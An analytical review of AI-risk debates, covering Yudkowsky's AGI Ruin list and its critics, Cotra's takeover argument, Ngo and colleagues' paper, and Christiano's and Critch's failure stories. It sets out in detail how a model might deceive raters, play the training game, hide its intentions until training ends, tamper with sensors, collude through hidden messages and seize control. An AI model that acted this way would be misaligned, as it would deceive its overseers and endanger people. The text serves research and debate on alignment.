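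Christiano disliked the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the risk. A laboratory powerful enough to shut down the world's computers could also dictate everything else, and governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary political influence was unlikely to work but still had better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity overall.

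The judgements about people got the shortest treatment. In entry 41, Yudkowsky took it as a bad sign that nobody else had written such a list. Christiano replied that his research group's report on getting AIs to reveal what they know described at least ten equally serious difficulties, about half of them not on Yudkowsky's list. MIRI had tried and failed to design an agent that would reliably let people shut it down, but Christiano thought this was weak evidence that nobody could, because society had put very little effort into alignment and he doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely.

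Paul Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky raised many good considerations but made assertions that went well beyond them. He offered to compete with Yudkowsky at predicting the future on any question Yudkowsky thought relevant. Richard Ngo, who had debated Yudkowsky at length, agreed in the comments. Ngo thought that if Yudkowsky understood his central ideas well enough to justify such confidence, he would not have found them so hard to explain.

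One reader, a mathematics graduate student moving into alignment, commented that he had privately written a list much like Christiano's, with eleven points in common. Yudkowsky asked why he had kept it private. The student said that a proper post would have been a lot of work, that he feared looking like a self-important newcomer, and that his anger would have shown. Other users blamed Yudkowsky's condescension. In Section C, Yudkowsky had complained that too few people challenged bad plans, but some readers found it harder to challenge him after reading that section.

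### Takeoff speed and help from AI

Much of the disagreement is about what the world will look like when the first AI capable of taking over arrives. Yudkowsky expected sharp jumps in ability. Christiano expected AI to improve AI research much as human researchers do, helping a little at first and then more, with no threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He thought that by the time one system could build nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones would already have killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human science. He also doubted that systems would hide their abilities and wait, because developers constantly train for impressive results and so select against models that hold back.

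Christiano argued that AI systems able to double the pace of AI research would also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He granted that this doesn't make the problem go away. But if both kinds of research accelerate together, alignment research need not fall behind during a fast takeoff.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, challenged several of these points in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written for the LessWrong Review of 2022 posts. She argued that a model trained in one area where data is plentiful might deliberately fail in another where data is scarce, so training wouldn't necessarily expose hidden abilities. She also argued that a measurable goal may be much easier to specify for AI research than for alignment research, in which case developers could train AI to be good at AI research long before they could train it to be good at alignment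 research.

She also offered a model of how smooth progress could still take people by surprise. Christiano had earlier favoured the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*², where *x* is the level of AI ability. Growth speeds up so quickly as ability rises that the curve, though smooth, reaches infinity at a finite date. Kosoy suggested two such curves, one for AI that helps research in mundane ways, such as providing tools, and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself. Progress follows whichever curve is higher.

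Suppose ability, *x*, grows according to d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², where *k* is how efficiently ability turns into further progress. The time left until the curve reaches infinity is then 1/(*kx*). With *x* at 0.1 and *k* at 1 per year, ten years remain. If a second curve, for self-improving AI, crosses the first at the same level of ability but has a *k* of 10, one year remains. Ability does not jump when the curves cross, and a graph of past progress would show nothing odd. Steady progress so far is therefore poor evidence against a second curve, though the model doesn't show that one exists.

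Yudkowsky and Christiano were never as far apart on pace as the labels "slow" and "fast" suggest. In both 2022 and 2026, Christiano saw a real chance that the world would go from large AI impacts to unrecognisable change within months. The remaining question is whether people could use those months well.

Kosoy agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and thought his old prediction that physicists would not find the Higgs boson had been badly biased. But she defended his way of handling uncertainty. Something a rocket's designers have overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. Human flourishing is a similarly narrow target, so not knowing how AI works should make people more worried. Christiano's own reply contained a partial answer, which was that there are also many possible routes to success and people actively looking for them.

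In the comments, Yudkowsky corrected Kosoy's description of him as hoping to solve alignment on paper, saying he didn't expect theory to work either. His message to humanity was to "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop, make themselves more intelligent, and only then continue.

### The dispute over evolution

Natural selection favours *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. People generally pursue food, sex, friends and status instead, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky argued that in this, the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence, the resulting minds wanted something other than what the process selected for. He added that the divergence came late, when human technology advanced very quickly by evolution's standards and many old assumptions failed together. Nate Soares,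 who led MIRI, used the term *sharp left turn* for the corresponding event in AI, when a system's abilities suddenly become general and the methods that kept it aligned stop working.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at about 5%, criticized the first half of the analogy in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). The essay responds to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had repeated the analogy. Pope wrote that a person's genome sets up how the brain learns, while the connections between neurons store what it has learned. In AI, the training code corresponds to the genome, and the network's weights correspond to those connections. Evolution changes genomes and has almost no direct influence on what any individual learns, whereas *gradient descent*, the standard training method, adjusts the weights directly.

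The usual comparison between prehistoric and modern people is therefore between two systems that learned from different experiences, not one trained system in two places. Ice cream is one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Evolution produced brains that register a reward for sugar and fat, so eating ice cream activates the reward circuits and makes a person keener on it. Pope thought the lesson for AI was simply not to reward it for doing bad things. He also argued that evolution could hardly have made our ancestors value genetic fitness when they had no concept of it, whereas an AI will have a concept of human values while developers are still training it.

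Pope conceded that avoiding bad rewards isn't easy, because developers often use reward models whose exact workings they don't know. That concession matters more than he allowed, because Yudkowsky had argued in entries 18 and 20 that an AI can earn reward by fooling its human raters and that the raters make systematic mistakes. Pope's mechanism explains why people like ice cream, but developers still have to notice everything that their rewards encourage.

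Yudkowsky commented that Pope's post about the podcast was rather long and asked for its strongest part. He then wondered why anyone would respond to an off-the-cuff podcast instead of an entry on his list. Pope had responded to entry 16 in a post seven months earlier, but that post had drawn less than 5% as many comments as the podcast post got in a day.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, then disputed the point about timing. Most animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope assumed that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation, culture would still move about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This estimate treats one update in a brain as equal to one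 step of evolution, which Pope considered conservative. He argued that human progress exploded because so much learning had previously been lost between generations. AI developers don't waste anything comparable, he argued, so there is no similar reserve for a model to unlock.

He still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AIs began doing AI research or sought out their own training data. But he expected either route to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to study in advance. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which prompted longer replies.

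In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the title of Pope's post. He argued that if human abilities had grown slowly over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, everyone would count that as good news about AI, so observing the opposite must be at least some bad news. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the evidence is strong. Mowshowitz also thought Pope's two routes to fast takeoff looked a lot like culture. He expected that if AI became as good as a human researcher, with many copies working at machine speed, vast superintelligence would follow within years at most, which seemed sharp enough to him.

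Another critic disputed the biology, pointing out that animals do pass things on by imitation and teaching, and that about 10% of the neurons in parts of a monkey's brain respond both to its own actions and to the same actions in others. If evolution already had such a channel, the critic argued, it is odd that so large a benefit went unused. What was new may have been culture, a search for useful ideas that ran across many brains and outlived them all. The critic concluded that nobody knows enough about what happened to rule out a similar surprise in AI. Pope replied that other conditions were doubtless necessary too, but that any full explanation that included the wasted learning would have the same implications for AI.

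The most useful contribution came from Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, who set evolution aside and pointed out that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains, by learning on their own. He then imagined a designer called Ev who builds the first humans, hoping that they will maximise their genetic fitness. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* retells it, Ev then goes away for 100,000 years. The important factor in this version is how closely anyone supervises the learning. Pope's optimism fits a model that developers train and correct continuously, while Yudkowsky's fears fit one that learns for long periods with nobody checking. Byrnes was mostly pessimistic because he expected future AI to be of the second kind.

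Other writers kept the comparison with biology but revised it. Christiano suggested in 2022 that animal breeding was a closer match for AI training than evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the current range of human behaviour, and that the process might break down only far beyond that range. Kosoy replied that the people being bred might learn to game the test. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution never selected for fitness as such, only for particular traits that happened to help. On this view, the analogy suggests that AIs will mostly do what training selected for.

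Evolution still shows that a process can select very hard for one thing and produce minds that want others. It is weak evidence of how often gradient descent does so, and experiments on trained models are better evidence.

### Shorter versions and the book

One user soon posted *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, which rearranged the list under plain headings because he found the original longer and less organised than he wanted. A commenter who hoped to show the summary to policymakers urged him to cut the pivotal act, which the commenter considered wildly inappropriate for military leaders or technology executives. The user kept the idea because he thought it essential, but removed the example of burning GPUs.

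Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, wrote a ten-point version of the list in April 2023. He had been referring people to the original, but found it long and too focused on technical problems. He began with the power of *STEM-level* AI, which can do science and engineering as well as human experts, and expected it to far surpass human abilities almost immediately. He said much less than Yudkowsky about the failings of other researchers, though he still thought neither the field nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously.

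Bensinger's main addition was to argue that most plans that would achieve something extraordinarily difficult, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain, would kill everyone if carried out, because they would succeed partly by seizing resources and removing anyone who might interfere. This would not require malice or self-awareness. The argument also depends on the claim that present methods will produce AIs whose plans are more like random picks from all such plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans.

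That step is the weak point. Pope had argued that the minds people are likely to build soon fall within quite a small range, fairly close to human minds, because developers train them mostly on human writing and the learning process resembles the brain's. Bensinger responded to this kind of argument by saying that a system can predict humans without being like them, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud. Both points seem right, but they don't settle how a very capable model trained on human text would choose its plans.

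*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, was for people who had never heard of the list, so it replaces the numbered entries with chapters that mostly begin with a parable and tells a failure story in the middle. In that story, a fictional AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and eventually wipes out humanity. Attacks on fellow researchers no longer dominate the book's ending.

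The central argument changed less. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", again uses evolution to argue that training won't give an AI the intended goals. But the remedy is different. In entry 4, Yudkowsky had dismissed simply deciding not to build AGI, because a pause by the leading developers would only buy time unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. The book calls for governments to agree on an international halt before anyone has a powerful AI. This replaces the pivotal act, in which one group uses such an AI to stop everybody else.

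Reviewers took the warning seriously, but many objected to its certainty. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called it the scariest book of the year and said the only question worth asking was whether its central claim was true. Another reviewer, who described himself as a rosy optimist by the standards of people who had studied the subject, put the odds at one in fifty that AI would kill everyone or take control of the world from humans. He rejected the book's near-certainty but agreed that the situation was dire.

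Critics who knew the forum debates noted that the book still used the old analogy. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* treated the fourth chapter as the book's main case against current alignment methods and proposed breeding as a replacement analogy, as Christiano had three years earlier. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but complained that it relied on vague theory and parables where they had expected evidence.

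Mowshowitz was more sympathetic. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that the book's underlying arguments already answered the objections in one critical post, though readers might not easily find the answers in a short, non-technical text. Yudkowsky's first version had put off readers because it was too long and poorly organized. The book was far easier to read, but readers had to look elsewhere for the replies to Pope or Christiano.

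## Ajeya Cotra's takeover argument and its rewriting as a conference paper

In July 2022, a month after Yudkowsky's list, Ajeya Cotra published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. By transformative AI she meant AI that could remake the world by drastically speeding up scientific research. She argued that, under three assumptions, misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over. Her argument barely mentions evolution and starts from an ordinary training run, in which an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and credited Christiano with influencing her views on alignment more than anyone else.

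### The assumptions

Magma trains Alex with what Cotra called *human feedback on diverse tasks*. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people working at a computer. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned reward. The tasks include mathematical puzzles, games, programming and business advice. Human raters score much of the work, sometimes using an automatic measure such as a game score. Training pushes Alex to maximise its total reward up to the end of each attempt, with later rewards counting for less.

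Cotra chose this method because developers were already using every part of it. Scaling it up would take a great deal of money and computing power, but no fundamentally new technique. Her three assumptions were:

- The method scales far. With bigger models and harder tasks, it eventually produces AI that can do frontier research by itself, and many copies of that AI could defeat humanity if they tried.
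- Companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can and don't stop short of that point.
- Companies make only a naive safety effort. They work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She thought the scaling assumption was plausible. She adopted the other two for the sake of argument, because conversations about takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs. A reader who expects companies to be careful can therefore accept her whole argument and still not expect a takeover. But she suspected the race would happen, in which case the least cautious developers would set the standard.

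Magma does more than the word "naive" suggests. Its researchers look for bad behaviour, train it away, and check on new cases that it is gone. Cotra expected this to deal with most familiar problems, such as prejudiced speech or an assistant that deletes a codebase, and she assumed that Alex would eventually pass every safety test Magma could devise. But Magma doesn't give feedback on Alex's internal reasoning, or use advanced methods in which AI helps people keep up with the AI they are supervising.

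The story is also simpler than the future Cotra expected. Alex learns in one giant training run, stays in the laboratory until it is ready, and then enters a world that earlier AI has hardly changed. Cotra expected slower progress and more specialised models that keep learning while in use, though she gave more than a 5% chance to transformative AI within ten years. She thought a messier story would mostly lead to the same conclusion. In a footnote she allowed for one exception. If many models nearly as capable as Alex already existed, people might use them to supervise it. This exception is a big one because companies usually build a series of models, each somewhat better than the last.

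### How honesty can lose

The argument first requires *situational awareness*, Cotra's term for a model's understanding of what it is, how people train it and how they will react to what it does. GPT-3, released in 2020, had little of this: it could say that OpenAI had trained it, but it couldn't reliably predict text about its own design. Cotra expected Alex to be more like a literature student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the grading. Alex could learn this without brilliant insight, because its tasks would be full of human feedback and it would have to understand machine learning to automate it. Hiding this information from Alex would destroy most of its commercial value.

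Alex could then notice that raters sometimes reward the wrong thing. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably score better by keeping quiet. She thought it would be surprising if modern raters made no equivalent mistakes. Raters might also underestimate harms that are rare or thinly spread, so Alex could score well by making a supply chain cheaper to run day to day but more likely to collapse in a crisis.

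Suppose a rater asks Alex whether sugar makes children hyperactive. Alex knows that controlled trials have found that it doesn't, but the rater is sure that it does. The rater gives 1 point for an answer that seems correct and 0 for one that seems wrong, so "no" scores 0 and "yes" scores 1. Even a careful, honest rater with strict instructions to reward honesty would score the answers this way, because they believe the true answer is false.

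Suppose Alex answers 100 questions and knows both the truth and what the rater believes. The table compares telling the truth every time with telling the rater what they already believe.

| Questions the rater is wrong about | Score for telling the truth | Score for agreeing with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

Better raters shrink the reward advantage that deception has over honesty. But as Cotra pointed out, even a perfect rater would only make the two tie, and training could then produce either strategy.

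Cotra called the winning strategy *playing the training game*. A model that plays it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people who control its rewards, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever doing so would earn it more reward. In the top row of the table, such a model still tells the truth 95 times out of 100, so it would look very honest in most tests.

Cotra didn't think flattery and white lies were catastrophic in themselves, since employees and politicians use them all the time. She worried that training would have selected for a strategy that usually looks like plain honesty and obedience, rather than for those traits themselves, and that nobody would know what that strategy would lead to when the stakes were higher.

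In the comments on the essay, one reader asked why training on reward should produce a model that values reward for its own sake. Cotra answered that she was agnostic about that. Her claim was about behaviour, and she saw the training game as a filter that models with many different motives could pass. This makes her argument harder to refute than the claim that AI will want reward, but it leaves Alex's motives unspecified, and she later needed to say something about them.

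### Why more feedback doesn't remove the incentive

The obvious remedy is to check the raters' work. Suppose Magma has experts re-examine one answer in ten, correct the score if the rater was wrong, and take away 10 points for a lie. If the experts know the truth about sugar, a lie earns 1 point when unchecked and loses 10 when checked, for an average of minus 0.1. The truth earns 0 when unchecked and 1 when checked, for an average of 0.1, so honesty scores slightly better. If the penalty is *P* points, lying scores better on average only when the experts check less than 1/(*P* + 2) of the answers, which is about 8% here.

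But if the experts share the rater's mistake, they will treat the true answer as a lie. The true answer then earns −1 on average, while the false answer always earns 1. That gap is 2 points, up from 1 before Magma hired any experts. A model that can tell which subjects the experts understand scores highest by being honest about those and agreeing with the rater about the rest.

Cotra considered a more elaborate version, in which older schoolchildren grade how honestly Alex treats younger ones, adults grade how honestly it treats the older children, and so on. She had little hope for it, because Alex would realise that the series has to stop somewhere and could act as if the best-informed people available were always watching.

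Cotra gave similar replies to other proposed remedies. She thought that if Magma set traps, Alex would learn to estimate which opportunities were traps. It might be confident that a security hole was real, for example, if finding the hole required knowledge that no human had. If Magma asked for explanations, it would reward persuasive ones. A greater variety of tasks and raters might make Alex more cautious, because it would be less sure what was going on, but it would still know that it was a model in training.

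This argument shows that training rewards playing the training game, but not that training will produce a model that plays it. Cotra made this distinction in a footnote, and many of the best objections concern it. Lying may be harder to learn than telling the truth, or early lessons may persist, as they do with children who learn not to steal while adults can still catch them. One reader noted that gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so it may never reach the highest-scoring strategy if the strategies along the way score poorly.

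The sugar example shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the probability that Alex lies when the rater is mistaken. In a standard simple model of reinforcement learning, the push towards lying more is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when Alex lies half the time and about 0.001 when it lies once in a thousand times, so the push is about 250 times weaker in the second case. Training therefore pushes a model that starts out almost always honest only very weakly towards lying, and even a slight built-in preference for the truth might keep it honest.

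Cotra answered that Alex could work out which answer would score best, as it would solve a math problem, so it wouldn't have to discover lying by chance. She also thought it risky to bet that gradient descent would be strong enough to produce a transformative model yet weak in just the way that suits people. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the bet would fail. A lot depends on whether honest habits form before the model can see what reward dishonesty would bring, which is much the same timing question Christiano had left open in 2019.

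### From the laboratory to a takeover

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of it to the internet. The copies think much faster than people, and they improve both their own design and the chips they run on. Cotra compared Magma's researchers to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The researchers keep giving rewards, but can base them only on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

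If Alex wants reward, it can now get more by taking control of whatever determines the reward. People would never give it the maximum every time, because training works only if better results get more reward. Alex might seize the data centre and edit the records, or threaten the people who enter the scores. If it cares about what people believe, it could show them invented logs.

One reader objected that controlling a data centre is much easier than controlling humanity. Cotra answers in the essay that Alex would also have to stop people from taking it back. In the comments she added that this need not mean killing everyone. She expected the AI systems to be effectively at war with humanity until their control was secure, with violence perhaps on the scale of past conquests by technologically stronger societies.

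A more awkward problem is that Magma trains Alex to maximise reward only up to the end of each attempt. A model that cared only about that would have no use for permanent control. Carl Shulman suggested that even a model doing a short task would have a reason to care who controls the records later if developers change old scores when they discover cheating. This is plausible, but it adds a step to the argument, and another reader thought that Alex would by default be more short-sighted than the people running Magma.

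Cotra also considered that Alex may want something else. She compared Magma to a company trying to control an advanced alien species by reward and punishment, and argued that the aliens would nearly always be better off free. She accepted that Alex might want to help people, and that this was more likely than a random goal because helpfulness earns reward early in training. But a helpful Alex would have had to play the training game as ruthlessly as any other Alex, or training would have pushed it to change. Its high scores would therefore be no better evidence of good motives than those of Christiano's influence-seeking systems.

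If Alex tried to take over too early, Magma would probably punish the attempt. Cotra expected this to teach Alex to wait, a risk that Christiano also raised in his 2023 talk.

This makes the argument very hard to test. If researchers find fewer and fewer bad behaviours, optimists can say that safety training works, and pessimists can say that models have learned what the tests look for. In an appendix, Cotra compared experiments on the models of 2022 to aliens studying mice to find out whether approaching humans would conquer the aliens. One reader replied in despair that people in the field seemed to deny that experiments could settle anything before it was too late. Cotra answered that she had meant only that it was hard to name a realistic experiment on existing models that would both change her mind and seem fair to people who disagreed. She would be reassured, for instance, if researchers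 could repeatedly predict the particular ways gradient descent falls short of the highest reward.

### Ngo's post and the paper

Richard Ngo posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the EA Forum on 11 August 2022. He wrote it as a short introduction for people who knew machine learning, and credited an earlier report by Cotra for the idea of walking through one illustrative training process. In his version, models begin with a mixture of good and bad goals while people can still catch most misbehaviour. Later the models understand their training well enough to exploit their supervisors' mistakes. Finally they surpass human intelligence and apply their goals on a much larger scale, where people can no longer supervise them.

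*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 30 August, according to its submission history. Ngo developed it further with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, and the three presented it at ICLR in 2024. Its central claim became more cautious as the paper developed.

| Version | Central claim | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's post, August 2022 | AGIs will probably pursue very undesirable goals unless people take substantial action | a main conclusion |
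| Early abstract with Chan and Mindermann | AGIs *could learn* to pursue very undesirable goals | in the abstract |
| Preprint of September 2023 | AGIs could learn goals that *conflict with human interests* | in the abstract |
| ICLR paper, 2024 | *hypothetical* AGI systems could learn misaligned goals and would be difficult to align | details in an appendix |
| Preprint of March 2024 | as in September 2023 | in the abstract and the main text |

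The last two rows date from the same spring. Ngo and colleagues kept the preprint abstract's warning that misaligned AGIs might irreversibly undermine human control but left it out of the conference abstract, so the milder wording probably reflects the venue more than a change of mind. Space explains some of the cuts, because the conference paper's main text is only nine pages long, but not why "large-scale risks" became "large-scale tail risks" in the introduction. Ngo and colleagues still told ICLR's readers that deploying power-seeking AGIs would be an unacceptable risk.

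### What changed in the argument

Ngo and colleagues kept Cotra's mistaken rater in the paper, writing that supervisors may regularly assign rewards based on false beliefs and that models may therefore learn the goal of being as convincing as possible. They added that a model might also learn bad goals by fixating on the machinery that records its reward, or by coming to value something that merely tends to accompany reward, such as acquiring resources. Ngo had predicted in the August post that misaligned goals *would* consistently earn the most reward once models understood their training, but in the paper the three gave reasons why such goals *might* be consistently correlated with reward.

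They also credited Cotra with the term "situational awareness". They replaced the training game with two kinds of behaviour. *Situationally-aware reward hacking* is exploiting errors in the reward when the model predicts that supervisors won't notice. *Deceptive alignment* is earning high reward mainly to serve some other goal. This improves on Cotra's single term, because a model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it to serve another goal may behave identically in training and quite differently afterwards.

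The paper illustrates deceptive alignment with a diagram by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Developers reward action *a*\*, but the model has an internal goal that favours a different action, *a*ᴿ. If the model plans only for the present, it chooses *a*ᴿ, and training changes it until it chooses *a*\*. If it plans further ahead, it chooses *a*\* throughout training so that training doesn't change its goal, then switches to *a*ᴿ once training ends. The example works only if the model already has a long-term goal and can detect when training is over, which is why Ngo and colleagues spent so much of the paper on those two conditions.

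Ngo and colleagues defined a goal more strictly in the ICLR version than in the preprint. Under the new definition, a model plans towards a goal if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently picks plans that it expects to produce the outcomes it favours. Researchers who examine the inside of a model therefore have something more definite to look for, though Ngo and colleagues left open how far existing models meet the definition.

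The conference paper changes when training ends, and this change gets less attention than it should. In Cotra's story, Magma keeps training Alex after deployment, so Alex still has rewards to seize. Ngo and colleagues assumed for simplicity that training stops before deployment. Their model turns on people because nobody can correct it any more, whereas Cotra's does so because it has become strong enough to take control of the correction process.

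The conference paper drops most of the drama of Cotra's essay, including Alex, Magma and the civilisation of copies running ahead of humanity. Its main text also omits the preprint's passage on how AI systems might collude, for example by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and the warning that AGIs which automate AI research could quickly produce superhuman successors. Cotra had argued that takeover was more likely than not under her assumptions. The paper gives no probability and claims only that takeover could happen, which is much easier to defend.

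### The evidence they added

Cotra had relied mainly on reasoning and everyday comparisons, but a conference paper needed a different kind of support, so Ngo and colleagues cited dozens of machine-learning studies. In one, developers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which made the raters think it had grasped the ball. The experiment is a real example of raters mistakenly approving a failure, though a model can learn this trick through trial and error without understanding anything about raters.

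They also ran two small tests. GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about the design and training of models like itself, on which earlier work had been inconclusive. It also judged with 100% accuracy whether news articles could have been part of its training data. Even when the researchers removed explicit dates, it could use clues such as a person having changed jobs. They conceded that this showed only that GPT-4 could recognise material from outside its initial training data. A deceptive model would have to distinguish reinforcement learning from real use without being asked.

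A revision of the conference paper between September 2023 and March 2024 added an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave when the prompt gave a later date. The behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. This supports the claim that deception could persist, but it is weak evidence about whether ordinary training would produce it. A 2025 revision added more direct evidence from newer models.

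Ngo and colleagues criticized the writing they had started from. They wrote that most earlier arguments used abstract concepts, and that those about deep learning were made "very informally, and with little engagement with the deep learning literature". They cited two examples, Cotra's essay and a 2020 report by Ngo himself.

Yet Ngo and colleagues admitted in their conclusion that many of their concepts were still abstract or informal. They also included a section defending "pre-formal" conjectures, on the grounds that neural networks are hard to inspect, new abilities can appear with little warning, and waiting for clean evidence might mean waiting too long. The ICLR version of that section has an extra sentence, addressed to reviewers, explaining that the paper's contribution is mainly conceptual, as is typical of position papers at the conference.

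## From the 2021 multi-agent stories to "Gradual Disempowerment"

More than a year before Cotra imagined one company training one model, two forum posts had described whole economies of AI systems built by many companies. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and, according to his profile, as an algorithmic stock trader, published the first on 31 March 2021. It reminded Christiano of a similar story he had written but not published, and he posted it a week later. The two then argued at length about whether their imagined disasters had the same cause.

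### Good news on every sensor

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and building sites, design robots, manage investments and help armies decide what to buy. At first people can follow what is happening. Later they can no longer judge a factory design or an investment argument, so they start judging by results. They check that shareholders get their money, that customers like the products, and that American cities survive in war games.

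This causes some early accidents. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city, as long as messages from the city say that all is well.

People respond to these accidents competently. They train AI financial advisers with a heavy penalty for any fraud discovered later, recalculate rewards when an audit is corrected, and monitor the city by satellite. They audit the auditors and watch each camera with a hundred others. The systems learn to avoid anything that might look suspicious even a year later. But the systems still aim to make things look good to people, and nobody has found a way to train them to pursue any other goal.

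Some systems are meant to warn people of danger. At first they explain real dangers, and people act on the warnings. Eventually people can't tell a true warning from an invented one. Ordinary auditors report no problem, while auditors trained to be sceptical always report one that they can't demonstrate in terms a human could follow. People stop reacting to any of these reports. They could still switch everything off, but a country that did so alone would give up its military strength, and most people are healthier, richer and happier than ever.

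In the end the systems tamper with the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Every sensor reading is perfect even though humans are dead or powerless.

The story gives Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay a definite ending. It also explains why repairs would stop working, whereas the essay mostly asserted that they would. People can use existing sensors to design new ones, but they can judge the new ones only by measures they already have. To do better, someone has to reason about what might go wrong, and human reasoning is slow compared with everything else in the story.

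Christiano made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in this story than he expected, and didn't offer it as a forecast. He put it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thought a mess was more likely, with AI systems stealing from people in many places while everybody shouted at each other. He had also assumed that the systems' goals would still be about how things look to people, which he considered one of the least realistic parts. Systems with other, hidden goals would turn on people sooner.

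One reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't expose the plot and collect an enormous reward. Christiano answered that if people could understand the evidence, they would already have trained an AI to explain it to them. The final plan must therefore look harmless to humans even after someone has pointed out every catch. The story depends heavily on this assumption, which Christiano admitted was more pessimistic than his usual view. He thought people would probably have enough time beforehand to use AI to solve alignment.

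Wei Dai expected a different failure to come first, with AI-powered propaganda driving people collectively mad. Christiano imagined that automated systems would read most messages before their recipients did and explain what the sender was trying to achieve. Dai didn't see how such a system could tell a friend who had honestly changed his mind from one whose AI was gradually working to convert the recipient.

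### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. ("Multipolar" means there are several powerful actors.) In the main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and it turns out that the software can do nearly all of a manager's job. Firms that adopt it fully make deals faster, and the others fall behind.

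The most automated firms begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they cover mining, property, construction, energy and robotic manufacturing, so they no longer need other firms. Critch called this network the *production web*. Human workers leave with very generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for the web's transactions, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Nobody can make a legal case against the firms, because American antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting wonderful products at very low prices. The firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web too much to stop it. The web gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and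 oxygen.

Critch then told two more versions of the story, which also end in human extinction. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the web's firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or become irrelevant.

Critch retold the story to illustrate what he called a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example was a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different points without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explained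 it through markets. Whether a market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators may explain an outcome better than anything a particular firm did.

In the production web, competition keeps the process going by replacing slow producers with faster ones, so shutting down one reckless company would do little to stop it. Critch thought it might be easier to change the process as a whole, by reducing competitive pressure and designing better ways for firms and countries to make agreements. He didn't think all such processes were bad. Organisations that run dangerous technology safely for decades also rely on routines that survive changes of staff.

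Some of his stories unfold much faster. In one, two countries each set up a system to detect attacks and retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions, and everybody dies. Putting people in charge of the final decision changes nothing if they have instructions to retaliate and are looking at a false reading.

Telling a story in several versions is a good way to show readers which details matter, which is often hard to tell in failure stories. But it doesn't show that the process is robust, because Critch decided how each version would end. He didn't tell one in which, say, the large economies agree on common rules in time.

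### Would aligning each system be enough?

In the comments, Christiano asked why the shareholders do so badly. A firm whose AI served its owners would also automate everything and trade at full speed, but it would give the owners the proceeds or spend them on whatever the owners wanted, including food and clean air. Competition explains why firms produce as much as they can, but not why the products stop going to people. Vanessa Kosoy raised the same problem and concluded that the systems in the story were misaligned in the usual way.

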